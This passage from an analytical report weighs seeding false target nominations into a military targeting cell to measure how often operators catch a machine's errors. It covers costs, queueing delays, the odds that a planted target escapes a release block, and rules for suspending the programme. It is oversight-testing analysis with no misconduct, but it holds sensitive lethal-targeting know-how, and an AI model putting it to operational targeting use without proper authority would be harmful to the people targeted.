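| Item | Assumption | Result over 246 plants (about 16 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator time | One minute per plant | About 4 hours |
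| Building the plants | Six hours each, including the independent check | About 1,480 hours |
| Checking the location before insertion | Ten minutes each | 41 hours |
| Expected escapes | Operators approve 20%; the block fails once in 10,000 approvals | 0.005 |
| Additional real errors caught | Catch rate on real errors rises by 10 points | About 8 |
| Additional genuine targets rejected | False rejection rate rises by 1 point | About 79 |

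The last two rows matter more than the minutes. If planting makes operators slightly more likely to refuse nominations, the cell loses about ten genuine targets for every additional mistake it catches. Some commanders would accept that trade-off, because the law favours refusal when there is doubt and many of the lost targets will turn up again. Others would not, especially if the lost targets were launchers about to fire.

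Those fifteen minutes can also cause more delay than they appear to. In the simplest model of a queue, nominations arrive at random and take an average of one minute to review. If an operator is busy for a share b of the time, the average wait before review is b/(1 − b) minutes. If plants then make up 3 per cent of the queue, the wait grows from 1 minute to 1.06 for an operator who was busy half the time, and from 19 minutes to 47.5 for one who was busy 95 per cent of the time. Plants therefore add the most delay in overloaded cells, which is also where a commander most needs to know the catch rate.

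Staff time for the library costs far more than operator time. At $100 an hour, building and checking 246 plants would cost about $150,000, excluding the design and certification of a release block. A permanent programme might need 1,000 plants, about the size of an airport library, which would take 6,000 hours to build. If ten operators shared the cell's 15 plants a day, each operator would see a particular plant about once every two years. Replacing a tenth of the library each year, as the European airport did, would take 600 hours a year. If software updates made the whole library obsolete every year, replacing it would take 6,000 hours a year. Several cells could share these costs, provided their operators did not discuss the plants with each other.

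Recorded feeds need the same library but no last-minute location check or release block. Their main drawback is the operator time they take. In a live queue, operators would have reviewed the real nominations anyway, so 246 plants add only about four hours. In recorded sessions at the same planting rate, operators have to review all 8,200 nominations, which takes about 137 hours away from real work. Planting at 10 per cent would reduce that to 41 hours but make false nominations unnaturally common. Saving operators' time is the best practical argument for live planting, though a large force could spare the 137 hours.

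An audit takes about as much work as building a library of false nominations. At six hours a case, examining 299 real approvals would take about 1,800 hours. The force would learn about the machine's real errors, as long as the auditors could establish what the objects were.

### How much the escape figure can bear

Multiplying 246 plants by a 20 per cent approval rate and a one-in-10,000 failure rate gives 0.005 expected escapes, or about one in 200 such programmes. A cell that planted 15 nominations every day would have about one escape every nine years on average, and ten such cells would together have about one a year.

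The expected number of escapes rises as operators catch fewer of the planted nominations. If they approved 80 per cent of them, it would be about 0.02, so live planting is most dangerous in the cells that most need testing.

The same average can also result from a small risk of a wholesale failure like NORAD's in 1979. Suppose the block never fails at random, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that somebody has configured it wrongly for the entire programme. The expected number of escapes is still 0.005, but if that mistake occurs, all 49 or so approved plants could get through.

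Cutting the operators' miss rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to offset the expected 0.005 escapes from live planting. That comparison treats every wrongful death as equal, which is reasonable for a commander who wants to minimise deaths. But it leaves out the difference between failing to catch a machine's mistake and creating a false target oneself, which would matter in law and to the victims' families and most of the public.

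### When to suspend planting

A force should write its rules for stopping the programme before it inserts the first false nomination, because a commander in the middle of a campaign will be tempted to explain away a warning sign. Anyone on the test team should be able to stop the programme, but only an officer whose record doesn't depend on the results should be able to restart it.

| What happens | What the force should do |
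|---|---|
| A plant passes any release block | Stop planting in every cell until independent investigators find the cause |
| An update changes the block, the data format or a link to weapons | Stop until engineers have retested the block on a disconnected copy |
| Friendly troops come under attack, or a warning could involve nuclear weapons | Remove all plants at once and keep them out until the emergency ends |
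| The queue grows beyond an agreed length | Pause, and test those conditions later with recordings |
| An operator treats a real nomination as a test | Pause in that cell and debrief everyone; end live planting there if it happens again |
| Operators reject too many seeded launchers | Lower the planting rate, or stop |

These pauses leave out the hardest hours, so the force should report how many hours it excluded and replay recordings of those hours to other operators.

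Planting should also end when it has answered the commander's question. Once 246 plants have fixed the catch rate to within about 5 percentage points, each further plant adds little information but carries the same risk of escape. A very bad result can justify stopping sooner. If operators catch only 20 of the first 50 plants, the 95 per cent interval runs from 28 to 54 per cent, and a stopping rule set in advance could end the test there. The commander would already know the check is failing, and should add a second reviewer or slow the queue before anyone plants another nomination.
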